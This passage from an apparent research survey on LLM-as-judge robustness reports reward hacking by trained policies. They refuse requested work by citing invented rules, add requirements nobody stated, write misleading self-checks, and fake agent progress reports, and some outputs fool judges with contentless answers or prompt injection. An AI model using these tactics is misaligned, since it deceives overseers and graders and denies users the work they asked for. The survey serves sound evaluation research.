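| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% |

The larger Qwen judge was more accurate than the smaller one but accepted contentless answers about five times as often. In the Llama family, a ninefold increase in size made hardly any difference, and both judges accepted most of the contentless answers. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the choice between Qwen and Llama made more difference than any change of size within either family.

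Zhao and colleagues also ran the attack on Qwen2.5 judges of seven sizes. The false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The pattern was similar on all five sets of problems.

The smallest judge's low false-positive rate is not evidence of robustness, because a useless judge that rejects nearly everything would also have a low rate. Its agreement with human graders was only 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it gave the right verdict on 55% of VerifyBench answers. For the other sizes, agreement with human graders was at least 0.80, so the fall and second rise in the false-positive rate need another explanation.

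The researchers' tentative explanation is that the smallest model compares the text literally and says no to any obvious mismatch. Models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters can recognize a loose similarity in meaning but can't check it, so they say yes too often. At 7 to 14 billion parameters, the models compare answers properly. The largest models can solve many of the problems themselves, so they may compare their own answer, rather than the policy's response, with the correct one. If their own answer is right, they say yes, even if the policy wrote only a colon.

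If this account is right, the largest judge should wrongly accept more answers on problems it can solve. The results for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge are consistent with this. It accepted contentless answers on 87.6% of trials with GSM8K, 78.7% with the harder MATH problems and 54.0% with the still harder AIME problems. Removing the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge nothing to solve, reduced these rates to 0.0%, 2.8% and 0.0%.

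Other results fit this explanation less well. The 70-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted slightly more contentless answers as the mathematics became harder, from 83.4% on GSM8K to 89.1% on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, one of the general collections, the largest Qwen judge still accepted 50.1% of contentless answers without seeing the question. On AIME, the same judge accepted the English word "Solution" 90.9% of the time and its Japanese equivalent 12.9% of the time, although the wording should hardly matter if a judge compares only its own answer with the correct one. Solving the problem independently may be part of the explanation, but the judge must also be reacting to what the response looks like.

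Targeted training had a much larger effect than size. Other researchers had fine-tuned Multi-sub RM, a 7-billion-parameter judge, on verdicts from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. It accepted only 1.1% of contentless answers, far fewer than the Qwen model or the model it was fine-tuned from. A model can evidently learn to judge ordinary answers from a larger one without also learning to accept contentless ones. Zhao and colleagues trained their own judges on the same data plus 20,000 empty opening sentences. These accepted 0.1% at 7 billion parameters and 0.8% at 32 billion, so the larger one had no advantage here either.

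### Comparisons between vendors

GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet all did far better than the largest open judges, but this is not evidence about size. Their developers have not published parameter counts, and the models also differ in training data, safety training and, for o1, reasoning before the answer. The three also have different weak points. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of contentless answers on one general collection but 28.2% on AIME. o1 did worst on GSM8K, where it accepted 17.6%, and accepted 0.4% on AIME.

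The same problem affects comparisons of how well judges resist prompt injection, an attack in which the policy's output contains instructions to the judge, such as a request for full marks. A large commercial judge may ignore these instructions because its developer trained it not to follow commands in the material it reads, while a small open judge may have had no such training. If the commercial judge resists more attacks, the cause could be size, vendor, training or some combination, and further tests on those two models can't separate them.

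Larger judges could even be easier to fool. A more capable model is usually better at following instructions, including those hidden in an answer, unless training has taught it whose instructions to follow. Measuring the effect of size alone would require judges of different sizes that went through the same training, ideally both with and without this safety training. The Qwen curve comes close to comparing judges that differ only in size, but it concerns contentless answers, which contain no instructions.

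Attacks that search for a judge's weak spots also suggest that training matters more than size. By Wang's account, Li, Wu and Liu's AdvJudge-Zero (2025) found short strings of control tokens that reversed judges' verdicts. After a judge was hardened against such strings, its false positives no longer jumped suddenly when a policy trained against it.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments cover different judge sizes. From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, larger Qwen2.5 judges were harder to fool both in Wang's training runs and in the test with contentless answers. The trend reverses at 32 and 72 billion, far above the size of the largest judge that Wang trained against. The only training run in either study with a judge that large is the one whose accidental collapse led Zhao and colleagues to the flaw. One run can't establish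 a trend, but it shows that a weakness found by a fixed attack can matter in training even when the judge is about ten times as large as the policy.

The judges also had different tasks. Wang's judges were not given the correct answer, so they had to find the mistake in a complete solution, and a model that is better at math should do this better. In the contentless tests, the judge was given the correct answer and only had to compare the response with it. Mathematical skill adds little to that comparison and may distract from it, so improving a model's math can help with the first task and hurt with the second.

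What the policy tends to write also matters, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Wang's policies had just learned from worked solutions, and in the samples from these runs, the accepted wrong answers were fluent solutions rather than stray symbols or empty openings. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about whether a judge would accept a lone colon. Starting with a policy that writes full solutions tests how well the judge finds errors. If the policy sometimes writes only an opening phrase, training also tests whether the judge checks for an answer at all.

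These results don't match the simple predictions of either the capability view or the optimization view. If greater capability protected a judge against every attack, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge would not have accepted a colon as an answer more often than the 7-billion-parameter one. The optimization view suggested that larger judges might do better on fixed attacks but not under training pressure, and the results were closer to the reverse. The evidence view fits the results on contentless answers better, where the judges had all the information they needed and the largest ones often failed to use it. But it doesn't explain why larger judges did better in training when none of the judges had the correct answer.

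The newest judges in these comparisons, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, are now well behind the frontier, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. Developers may have trained later models on these phrases, which would lower the error rates without showing that the models check answers more carefully. The Qwen results also can't be extrapolated to larger or newer judges. The trend from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters suggested that the 72-billion-parameter judge would be the hardest to fool, but it wasn't.

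## Whether judges that reason before scoring are fooled less

Many recent models can either answer at once or write out their reasoning first, so researchers can test the same model as a judge with and without reasoning. This is a cleaner comparison than one between models of different sizes. Reasoning usually makes a judge more accurate on ordinary answers, but its effect on manipulated answers depends on the model and the task. In a large training experiment, policies still learned to fool reasoning judges, and their outputs also fooled the gold standard.

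### Accuracy and consistency on fixed tests

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared the two modes of three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known winner. The judges saw each pair in both orders, so a habit of favoring the first response could not raise their scores. The table gives their accuracy without and with reasoning:

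| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points at every size. With it, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored 77.9%, close to the 79.1% that the 4-billion-parameter judge scored without it. But reasoning did not make up for a lack of basic ability. Even with reasoning, the smallest judge scored below the 50% expected from guessing on Safety and on Chat Hard, which contains subtle comparisons.

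Reasoning also made some correct verdicts wrong. On Chat Hard, it corrected the largest judge's verdict on 22.5% of items and introduced a mistake on 4.0%. On the Reasoning set, the figures were 16.6% and 1.7%. Although the new mistakes are far fewer than the corrections, training a policy against the judge would favor responses that trigger them.

For the largest judge, reasoning took about 1.8 times as much computation as a direct verdict. Seven worked examples in the prompt took about eight times as much and raised average accuracy by only 4.5 points, compared with 10.5 for reasoning. A reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped less than reasoning did. The exception was Safety, where a direct-scoring judge with a detailed rubric reached 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for a reasoning judge without one.

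Jayarao and colleagues then tested the largest judge's resistance to six manipulations. Consistency is the share of verdicts that stayed the same:

| Manipulation | Consistency without reasoning | Consistency with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Making the worse response longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
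| Attributing a response to a named model or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Attributing a response to a member of a demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | 89.2% | 93.8% |

Reasoning improved average consistency under every manipulation, with small exceptions in individual categories. On Chat Hard, for example, attributing a response to a model or an expert changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning than without it.

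Much of the improvement may come from the reasoning judge being more consistent in general, rather than from resistance to particular tricks. The irrelevant sentence, which might say that an assistant volunteers at an animal shelter, gives no reason to prefer either response, yet it changed 10.8% of the direct-scoring judge's verdicts and 6.2% of the reasoning judge's. Both judges sampled their outputs at random, so some verdicts on close pairs would probably have changed without any manipulation. Compared with the irrelevant sentence, the claim about majority opinion lowered the direct-scoring judge's consistency by another 2.6 points and the reasoning judge's by another 2.0. By this measure, reasoning gave hardly any specific protection against that claim, but it gave more against length and order, where the gaps between the two judges were largest.

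### Larger reasoning models and false claims

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on much larger models. They compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a direct-scoring model from the same family, and Llama 3.3 70B with a version that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. Some tasks were pairs of responses with a human preference, and others were multiple-choice questions with ten options and one correct answer.

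In one test, the prompt falsely claimed that most people favored the wrong answer. In another, it lent the wrong answer the support of an authority. The table gives the average loss of accuracy over four datasets, in percentage points:

| Judge | Reasons first | False majority, preference pairs | False authority, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 20.5 | 11.3 |
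| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| R1-style Llama 70B | Yes | 27.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 7.3 | 6.5 |

In both model families, the reasoning model lost less accuracy to false majorities than its counterpart, although Wang and colleagues describe reasoning models as more vulnerable to them. For the Llama pair, this is partly because the reasoning version was less accurate to begin with on some datasets and so had less to lose. With the false claim in the prompt, the reasoning version was right 40% of the time on average and the original 37%. DeepSeek-R1's advantage over DeepSeek-V3 was clearer, at 50% against 39%. In the false authority test, reasoning halved the loss for DeepSeek but increased it for Llama. GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, lost the least in both tests, so other differences between models can matter more than reasoning.

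The measurements are also noisy. On the mathematics questions without any manipulation, the R1-style Llama model scored 37% in the first test and 57% in the second, although the conditions were nominally identical. That 20-point difference is larger than half of the losses in the table. The DeepSeek results go in the same direction in both tests, which makes them more credible than any single comparison.

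The models' written reasoning helps show how a false claim affects their verdicts. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning models usually began with an independent assessment, noted that it conflicted with the majority, and then gradually reworked their criteria until these supported the majority's choice. The final text still read like independent judgment. In these cases the reasoning justified the false claim instead of exposing it, though written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its verdict.

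The paper also reports that reasoning models tended to prefer whichever response came later. However, DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, had a much stronger preference of this kind than DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On one dataset, DeepSeek-V3 was right 93% of the time when the better response came second and 39% when it came first, compared with 85% and 60% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning therefore can't have created this preference in the DeepSeek family, and it may have reduced it.

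The other weakness seems more closely tied to reasoning. When the researchers inserted a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between the two responses, reasoning models chose the later response more often. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards text resembling careful thought. If they are right, a judge trained to reason may give credit for signs of reasoning in the responses it grades.

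### Reasoning about contentless answers

Zhao and colleagues tested whether reasoning protects reference-based judges from the ten contentless answers. They told four judges to compare the answers step by step, sampled five judgments of each response and took the majority verdict. The table gives the share of contentless answers that each judge accepted, first with a single direct verdict and then with reasoning and the vote:

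| Problems | Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% → 95.5% | 12.8% → 87.6% | 83.4% → 96.7% | 79.1% → 77.9% |
| MATH | 78.7% → 81.0% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 85.6% → 42.5% |
| AIME | 54.0% → 38.1% | 3.9% → 4.2% | 89.1% → 57.4% | 82.0% → 7.9% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% → 5.3% | 9.0% → 34.6% | 66.2% → 43.4% | 55.0% → 30.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% → 34.5% | 15.2% → 23.9% | 76.6% → 66.8% | 83.0% → 48.4% |
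| Average | 66.8% → 50.9% | 12.6% → 40.4% | 80.6% → 69.4% | 76.9% → 41.5% |

Reasoning before scoring made three of the four judges less likely on average to accept contentless answers, but they still accepted between 41% and 69% of them. The smaller Qwen judge, by far the hardest of the four to fool without reasoning, became more than three times as likely to accept them. On GSM8K, its false-positive rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%.

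The researchers didn't test reasoning and voting separately, but the reasoning prompt must account for most of that rise. In the direct condition, they recorded each judge's most probable verdict, and a majority of five samples would usually give the same verdict.

The results support the suggestion that some judges check their own solution instead of the response. A step-by-step prompt lets judges solve the problem themselves. With this prompt, all four judges accepted contentless answers most often on GSM8K, where the problems are easiest to solve, less often on MATH, and least often on AIME. Without reasoning, only the largest Qwen judge showed this pattern.

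This would also explain an apparent conflict with earlier research. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others in which reasoning and voting improved judges that had no reference answer. Those judges had to check the solution itself, so reasoning helped with their task instead of distracting from it.

A direct test would remove the question from the reasoning prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. Zhao and colleagues removed it only from the direct-scoring prompt. General-Verifier is a partial counterexample. Its instructions are to reason step by step but not to solve the problem, yet it accepted "Thought process:" on more than half of the MATH problems and 87.0% of the AIME problems. Either it solved the problems anyway, or solving the problem isn't the only way that reasoning goes wrong.

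### Training policies against reasoning judges

Fixed tests can't show what happens when a policy has thousands of chances to find a judge's mistakes. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by researchers at Meta and Yale, studies this experimentally. Like Gao and colleagues' work on scalar reward models, it uses a stronger model as the gold standard to train the judges and evaluate the policies. The gold standard is gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

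The researchers first had gpt-oss-120b score about 164,000 responses to a wide range of user requests, from 0 to 9. They then used these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models as judges:

- The direct-scoring judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the score immediately.
- The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning as well as its scores. This kind of imitation is called distillation. The researchers then trained them further with GRPO.

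In the GRPO stage, a judge that gave a score of ŝ when the gold-standard score was s received a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81. A judge that was three points off received about 0.89, and one that gave no valid score received −1. This stage mostly taught the judges to finish their output in the right format. The share of malformed outputs, such as those that repeated without stopping, fell from 5–10% to less than 1%.

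Finally, the researchers used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B as policies against the judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gave a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to a score of 8, the policy received a reward of 7.4. The gold standard then scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new requests.

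Most policies trained against direct-scoring judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge. Their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but the policies trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge also ended up reward hacking. For the Llama policy trained against this judge, the researchers tried four strengths of a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and none prevented the fall.

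Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also eventually received nearly the maximum score from those judges, but their gold-standard scores kept rising too. The gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. From the scores alone, the researchers could have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

### What the policies had learned

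The responses were worthless. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Every output they read contained a refusal based on an invented rule, followed by text that praised the refusal and looked as if it came from outside the response.

One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success. The policy refused, citing an invented rule, and gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge, gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The judge's written reasoning treated the rule as real, concluded that refusing was the right response, and found nothing adversarial in the output. The reasoning was sound except for the false premise that the rule existed, which came from the output being graded.

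Preliminary runs had produced manipulative outputs, so the researchers had already marked where each response began and ended and told the judge to give a very poor rating to anything written to win a high score. After discovering the new strategy, they changed the prompt's format and content and added rules aimed specifically at it. The gold-standard judge still failed to detect it, even though OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b with prompt injection in mind.

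The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared each model's responses with those of a baseline model. On the 250 creative-writing requests, where the baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50% would mean matching it, the Llama policy scored 89.6%. The policy has 8 billion parameters and refuses to write, yet it scored higher than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

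The strategy was less effective on the benchmark's 500 hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems. The policy scored 39.1% there, close to the score of the much larger Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen policies did not reach the Llama policy's level on Arena-Hard, which the researchers suspect is due to differences between the starting models. How far a policy can exploit a judge therefore depends partly on the policy, even with the same judge and training method.

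A smaller follow-up used judges that compared responses in pairs, and rewarded each response by the share of the others in its group that it beat. As before, training with the direct-scoring judge led to reward hacking that the gold standard detected, while training with the reasoning judge produced a policy that the gold standard rated highly. On Arena-Hard, this policy scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, about level with o3 on both.

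This policy had instead learned to add requirements that the user had never stated and then meet them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own wishes, so it marked down the other response for ignoring them. Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts tell the judge to write its own answer before it compares the two responses, but the policy still scored highly. A judge that misunderstands the request can carry that misunderstanding into its own answer.

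### Distillation, effort and agreement

Several variations on the main experiment help explain why the gold-standard score kept rising under the reasoning judges. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary responses before policy training. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score of the trained policies |
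|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct-scoring | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | Hacking more severe than at medium effort |
| 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than at low effort, worse than at high effort |
| 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.9 | Kept rising |
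| 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | Kept rising |

In the first variation, the researchers skipped distillation and trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges with GRPO alone. These judges still reasoned before scoring and learned from the gold standard's scores, but policies trained against them learned the same kind of reward hacking as policies trained against the direct-scoring judges. Reasoning before scoring was therefore not enough to produce the main result, and the judge also had to learn from the gold standard's reasoning.

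An untuned Qwen3-4B reasoning judge was no better. It soon gave the policies higher scores, but their gold-standard scores improved very little. This judge is the experiment's closest match to ordinary practice, in which a developer prompts an existing model to judge.

The second variation changed how much the judge reasoned. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b reason at low, medium or high effort and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter judge on each set of reasoning. The resulting judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average. More reasoning led to better policies, as scored by the gold standard. To keep the scores comparable, the researchers dropped examples where the gold standard's verdict differed from the one it gave at high effort. This left about 125,000 examples for the low-effort judge and about 165,000 for the others. The low-effort judge therefore trained on fewer and probably easier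 examples, which may explain some of its weakness.

The third result is that a judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary responses was a poor guide to what happened in training, as accuracy was in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. The 14-billion-parameter direct-scoring judge agreed with the gold standard more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but only the policies trained against the smaller judge kept improving by the gold standard's measure. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges with and without distillation differed by less than one point in agreement but produced opposite outcomes. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the gold standard raised its agreement to 89.7 but did not prevent reward hacking.

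A likely reason is that the agreement test used responses from models that had not trained against any judge. Two judges can agree with the gold standard equally often on such responses and still score the strange outputs that appear late in training very differently. A judge that has learned only the gold standard's scores may rely on whatever usually goes with a high score, while one that has learned its reasoning may continue to agree with it on more unfamiliar outputs.

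### Resistance or shared blind spots

These results have two possible explanations. Reasoning judges may have been harder to fool, so the policies had to search longer and find a more sophisticated exploit. Or distillation may have passed the gold standard's blind spots on to the judges, so that whatever fooled a judge also fooled the gold standard.

There is some evidence that reasoning judges do resist exploits. The exploits that worked on direct-scoring judges earned low gold-standard scores. Policies trained against the larger reasoning judges kept high gold-standard scores, so they could not have relied on those exploits, and the distilled judges must have rejected at least some of the cruder ones. Gold-standard scores eventually declined for policies trained against the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but even these policies peaked higher and hacked less severely than those trained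 against the direct-scoring judge of the same size.

The control without distillation is the best evidence for shared blind spots. Judges that learned to reason through GRPO alone kept little of the advantage, though they should have kept much of it if reasoning itself provided the resistance. The effect of reasoning effort fits either explanation, because a longer reasoning trace gives the judge more time to check an output and more of the gold standard's habits to copy.

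The two explanations can both be true. Distillation seems to have made the small judges better at matching gpt-oss-120b's judgments of unusual outputs. They could recognize the bad outputs that gpt-oss-120b recognized, so cruder exploits stopped working. But they also accepted an invented rule when gpt-oss-120b did, and the policies converged on exploiting that mistake.

GPT-4.1 made the same mistake on Arena-Hard, so the mistake was not limited to gpt-oss-120b and its copies. But OpenAI developed both models, and they may share training data or methods. Arena-Hard also allows Gemini 2.5 as a judge, which would have tested whether another developer's model made the mistake too. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are more clearly identified and its results are easier to reproduce.

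The way the two kinds of judge spread probability across scores may also have contributed. The reward used the probabilities of all ten scores, so a direct-scoring judge could reward a policy for slightly raising the judge's confidence in a higher score. A reasoning judge has usually settled on a score by the time it writes the number, so its probabilities may be more concentrated and give the policy less information. Policies did earn high rewards faster under the low-effort judge than under the medium-effort one. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it would not account for the effect of distillation.

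The reasoning judges' failure is in one respect more dangerous for a developer, because it is harder to detect from the stronger model's scores. Those scores fell when a policy exploited a direct-scoring judge, but with a distilled reasoning judge they rose fastest just as the policy was probably learning the exploit. Reading a sample of the outputs revealed the problem immediately. Distilling a small judge from a large model and then monitoring training with that same large model is a natural way to save money, but it removes the independence that makes monitoring useful.

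It is less clear how good the policies were before their scores rose rapidly. If their early responses were honest attempts, stopping training after a few hundred steps might have kept a real improvement. The gold standard can't be used to check this, because it gave high scores to both good responses and manipulative refusals. Human graders could check by comparing responses from different stages of training without knowing which stage each came from.

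A replication could separate the two explanations by distilling reasoning judges from another developer's model while keeping gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. If the policies' gold-standard scores still rose, blind spots shared by teacher and student would be a less likely cause. Problems with an answer key would allow an even clearer test, because a refusal would be marked wrong however well the policy argued for it. Wang's experiments on judge size used such problems, but none of the judges reasoned before giving a verdict. Repeating those runs with reasoning turned on for the judges would show whether the policies became better at arithmetic or only better at convincing the judge.

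## Whether reasoning shown to the judge can persuade it of wrong answers

When a judge sees the policy's reasoning as well as its answer, it can check the steps and may catch a mistake that the answer alone would hide. But the reasoning can also persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer, for example through confident language, claims to have checked the work or false reports of progress. Policies trained against reasoning judges used the same kind of persuasion when they praised their own refusals.

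Suppose a shop takes 25% off a $40 shirt and then adds 10% sales tax to the reduced price. The right answer is $33, because the reduced price is $30 and the tax is $3. A policy subtracts 10% from 25%, takes the resulting 15% off $40 and answers $34. A judge shown only "$34" has to solve the problem itself to find the error, but a judge that is also shown the steps only has to recognize that the two percentages apply to different amounts and so can't be subtracted.

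Suppose the policy adds, "Let me double-check. 15% of 40 is 6, and 40 − 6 = 34. Confirmed." The arithmetic is right, but the check repeats the mistaken plan, so it would have confirmed any answer the plan produced. To reject this version, the judge has to find the same mistake as before and ignore the word "confirmed". The policy could also invent a second check, such as "$30 plus tax also comes to $34", which the judge can catch only by redoing the sum.

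Trusting self-checks can still make a judge more accurate on ordinary answers. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right, and self-checks appear in 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. An answer with a self-check is then right 67% of the time. If training rewards self-checks until every answer includes one, that share falls to 50%, and a judge that still treats them as evidence of a right answer will accept too many wrong ones.

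### The same answers with and without a trace

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed judges the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the answers, using 500 questions each from Natural Questions, whose answers are single facts; HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts; and the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH.

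The ten judges gave direct verdicts without a reference answer. Tu and colleagues asked them to reply "certain" if they were sure an answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise, and counted "certain" as acceptance. The gold standard came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared each answer with the answer key. Zhao and colleagues had found this model accurate on ordinary answers like these, but not on answers without content.

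The table covers Natural Questions, where only 23.2% of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy's answers were right. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, and the table converts them to shares of the wrong and right answers. Each cell gives the rate without the trace, then with it:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
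| Qwen3 32B | 75% → 80% | 5% → 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% → 74% | 6% → 6% |
| GLM-4-Z1 32B | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Tu and colleagues class the last three judges as strong because they are large and answer such questions accurately themselves. When shown the reasoning trace, all seven weaker judges accepted more wrong answers, while the three strong ones accepted fewer. GLM-4-Z1 was the hardest of the ten to fool without traces, but with them it accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

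The strong judges also rejected more right answers, so part of their improvement came from being stricter. Claude's overall accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, which favors a judge that rejects more answers. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and the same error rates, Claude's accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74% and GPT-4o's from 79% to 77%, while DeepSeek's would have risen from 73% to 76%. By this measure, only DeepSeek became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, traces from the same policy made all three strong judges stricter and slightly less accurate overall.

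On GSM8K the problem is reversed, because 94% of the policy's answers were right. Seeing the traces raised the smallest Qwen judge's accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the traces had greatly improved this judge, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94.0%.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 was the policy, its reasoning traces persuaded even the strong judges to accept most of its wrong answers on Natural Questions. GPT-4o accepted 17% of them without the traces and 87% with them. The share rose from 12% to 63% for Claude, and from 18% to 94% when DeepSeek judged its own answers. Without the traces, all three judges accepted a smaller share of DeepSeek's wrong answers than of the small Qwen policy's, so the answers themselves were not especially convincing.

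The traces of the three Qwen policies had much less effect on GPT-4o than DeepSeek's did. They changed the share of wrong answers it accepted by −2, +7 and +6 percentage points, from the smallest policy to the largest, compared with +70 for DeepSeek. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's traces are better organized and more plausible even when the answer is wrong, but they did not test this. A judge that is barely affected by one policy's reasoning may still be misled by another's.

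### Coherence and factual errors

Tu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a trace's fluency from that of its factual correctness. To disrupt fluency, they inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. To add factual errors, they made some of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The inserted statements were themselves fluent, so the first change tests coherence rather than fluency.

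The table gives the share of all answers, right and wrong, that four judges accepted when the statements came at the start of the trace. The questions were again from Natural Questions, but 44.8% of the answers in this sample were right.

| Judge | No trace | Original trace | Four true statements added | One of the four made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
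| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Coherence mattered much more than a single factual error. For the Qwen judge, the irrelevant statements canceled the whole effect of the trace, and making one of them false lowered acceptance by only 2 more points. Adding more false statements had no consistent effect. The position of the statements also mattered. When the true irrelevant statements came at the end of the trace, the Qwen judge still accepted 86.0% of answers and GPT-4o accepted 39.2%.

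The extra rejections don't show that the judges got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Since 44.8% of the answers were right, GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of the right ones when it accepted only 18.4% overall. DeepSeek must have rejected nearly all of them. A policy trained against such judges would learn to write smooth, focused reasoning, because that is easier than answering correctly.

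The false statements were unrelated to the questions, so the experiment can't show how well judges detect an error that the answer depends on. One of the paper's examples suggests why such errors are harder to detect. The small Qwen policy had to name the girl in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns". It placed the song on the wrong album, named the wrong woman, wrote that it should make sure, and then repeated the claim. The trace was coherent apart from its false premises, and the weak judges accepted the answer. A judge needed outside knowledge of the video to reject it.

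### False reports of an agent's progress

Judges of AI agents can often check the agent's reasoning against other evidence. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), agents carried out tasks on websites, and judges decided whether they had succeeded. The judges saw the task, each action, the screenshots and the agent's reasoning at every step. For 800 recorded runs, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Rewriting the reasoning can't turn a failed run into a success, so a robust judge would not change its verdict.

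In one run, the user wanted a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, from March 30. The agent clicked on March 31, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged the run a failure. After the reasoning shown to the judge was rewritten to include a claim that the agent had selected March 30, Gemini judged the run a success, although the record still showed the click on March 31.

Inventing progress in this way was the most effective of the five kinds of rewriting. It raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 27 percentage points, from a starting rate of 29%. Rewriting the reasoning to sound more confident, without adding any claims, typically raised judges' rates by 5 to 10 points. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, invented progress still raised GPT-4o's rate by 17.5 points, so difficulty reading images can explain only part of the effect.

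The nine judges came from several developers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of size. But larger judges were not necessarily harder to fool. With invented progress, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL accepted more than half of the failed runs, as did the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4.1V. Performance on the original traces was also a poor predictor of how easily a judge was fooled. GLM-4.1V and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly the same F1 score on those traces, which combines the share of accepted runs that were real successes with the share of successes that the judge accepted. But invented progress raised GLM-4.1V's false-positive rate by 20 to 30 points and Claude's by about 7.5.

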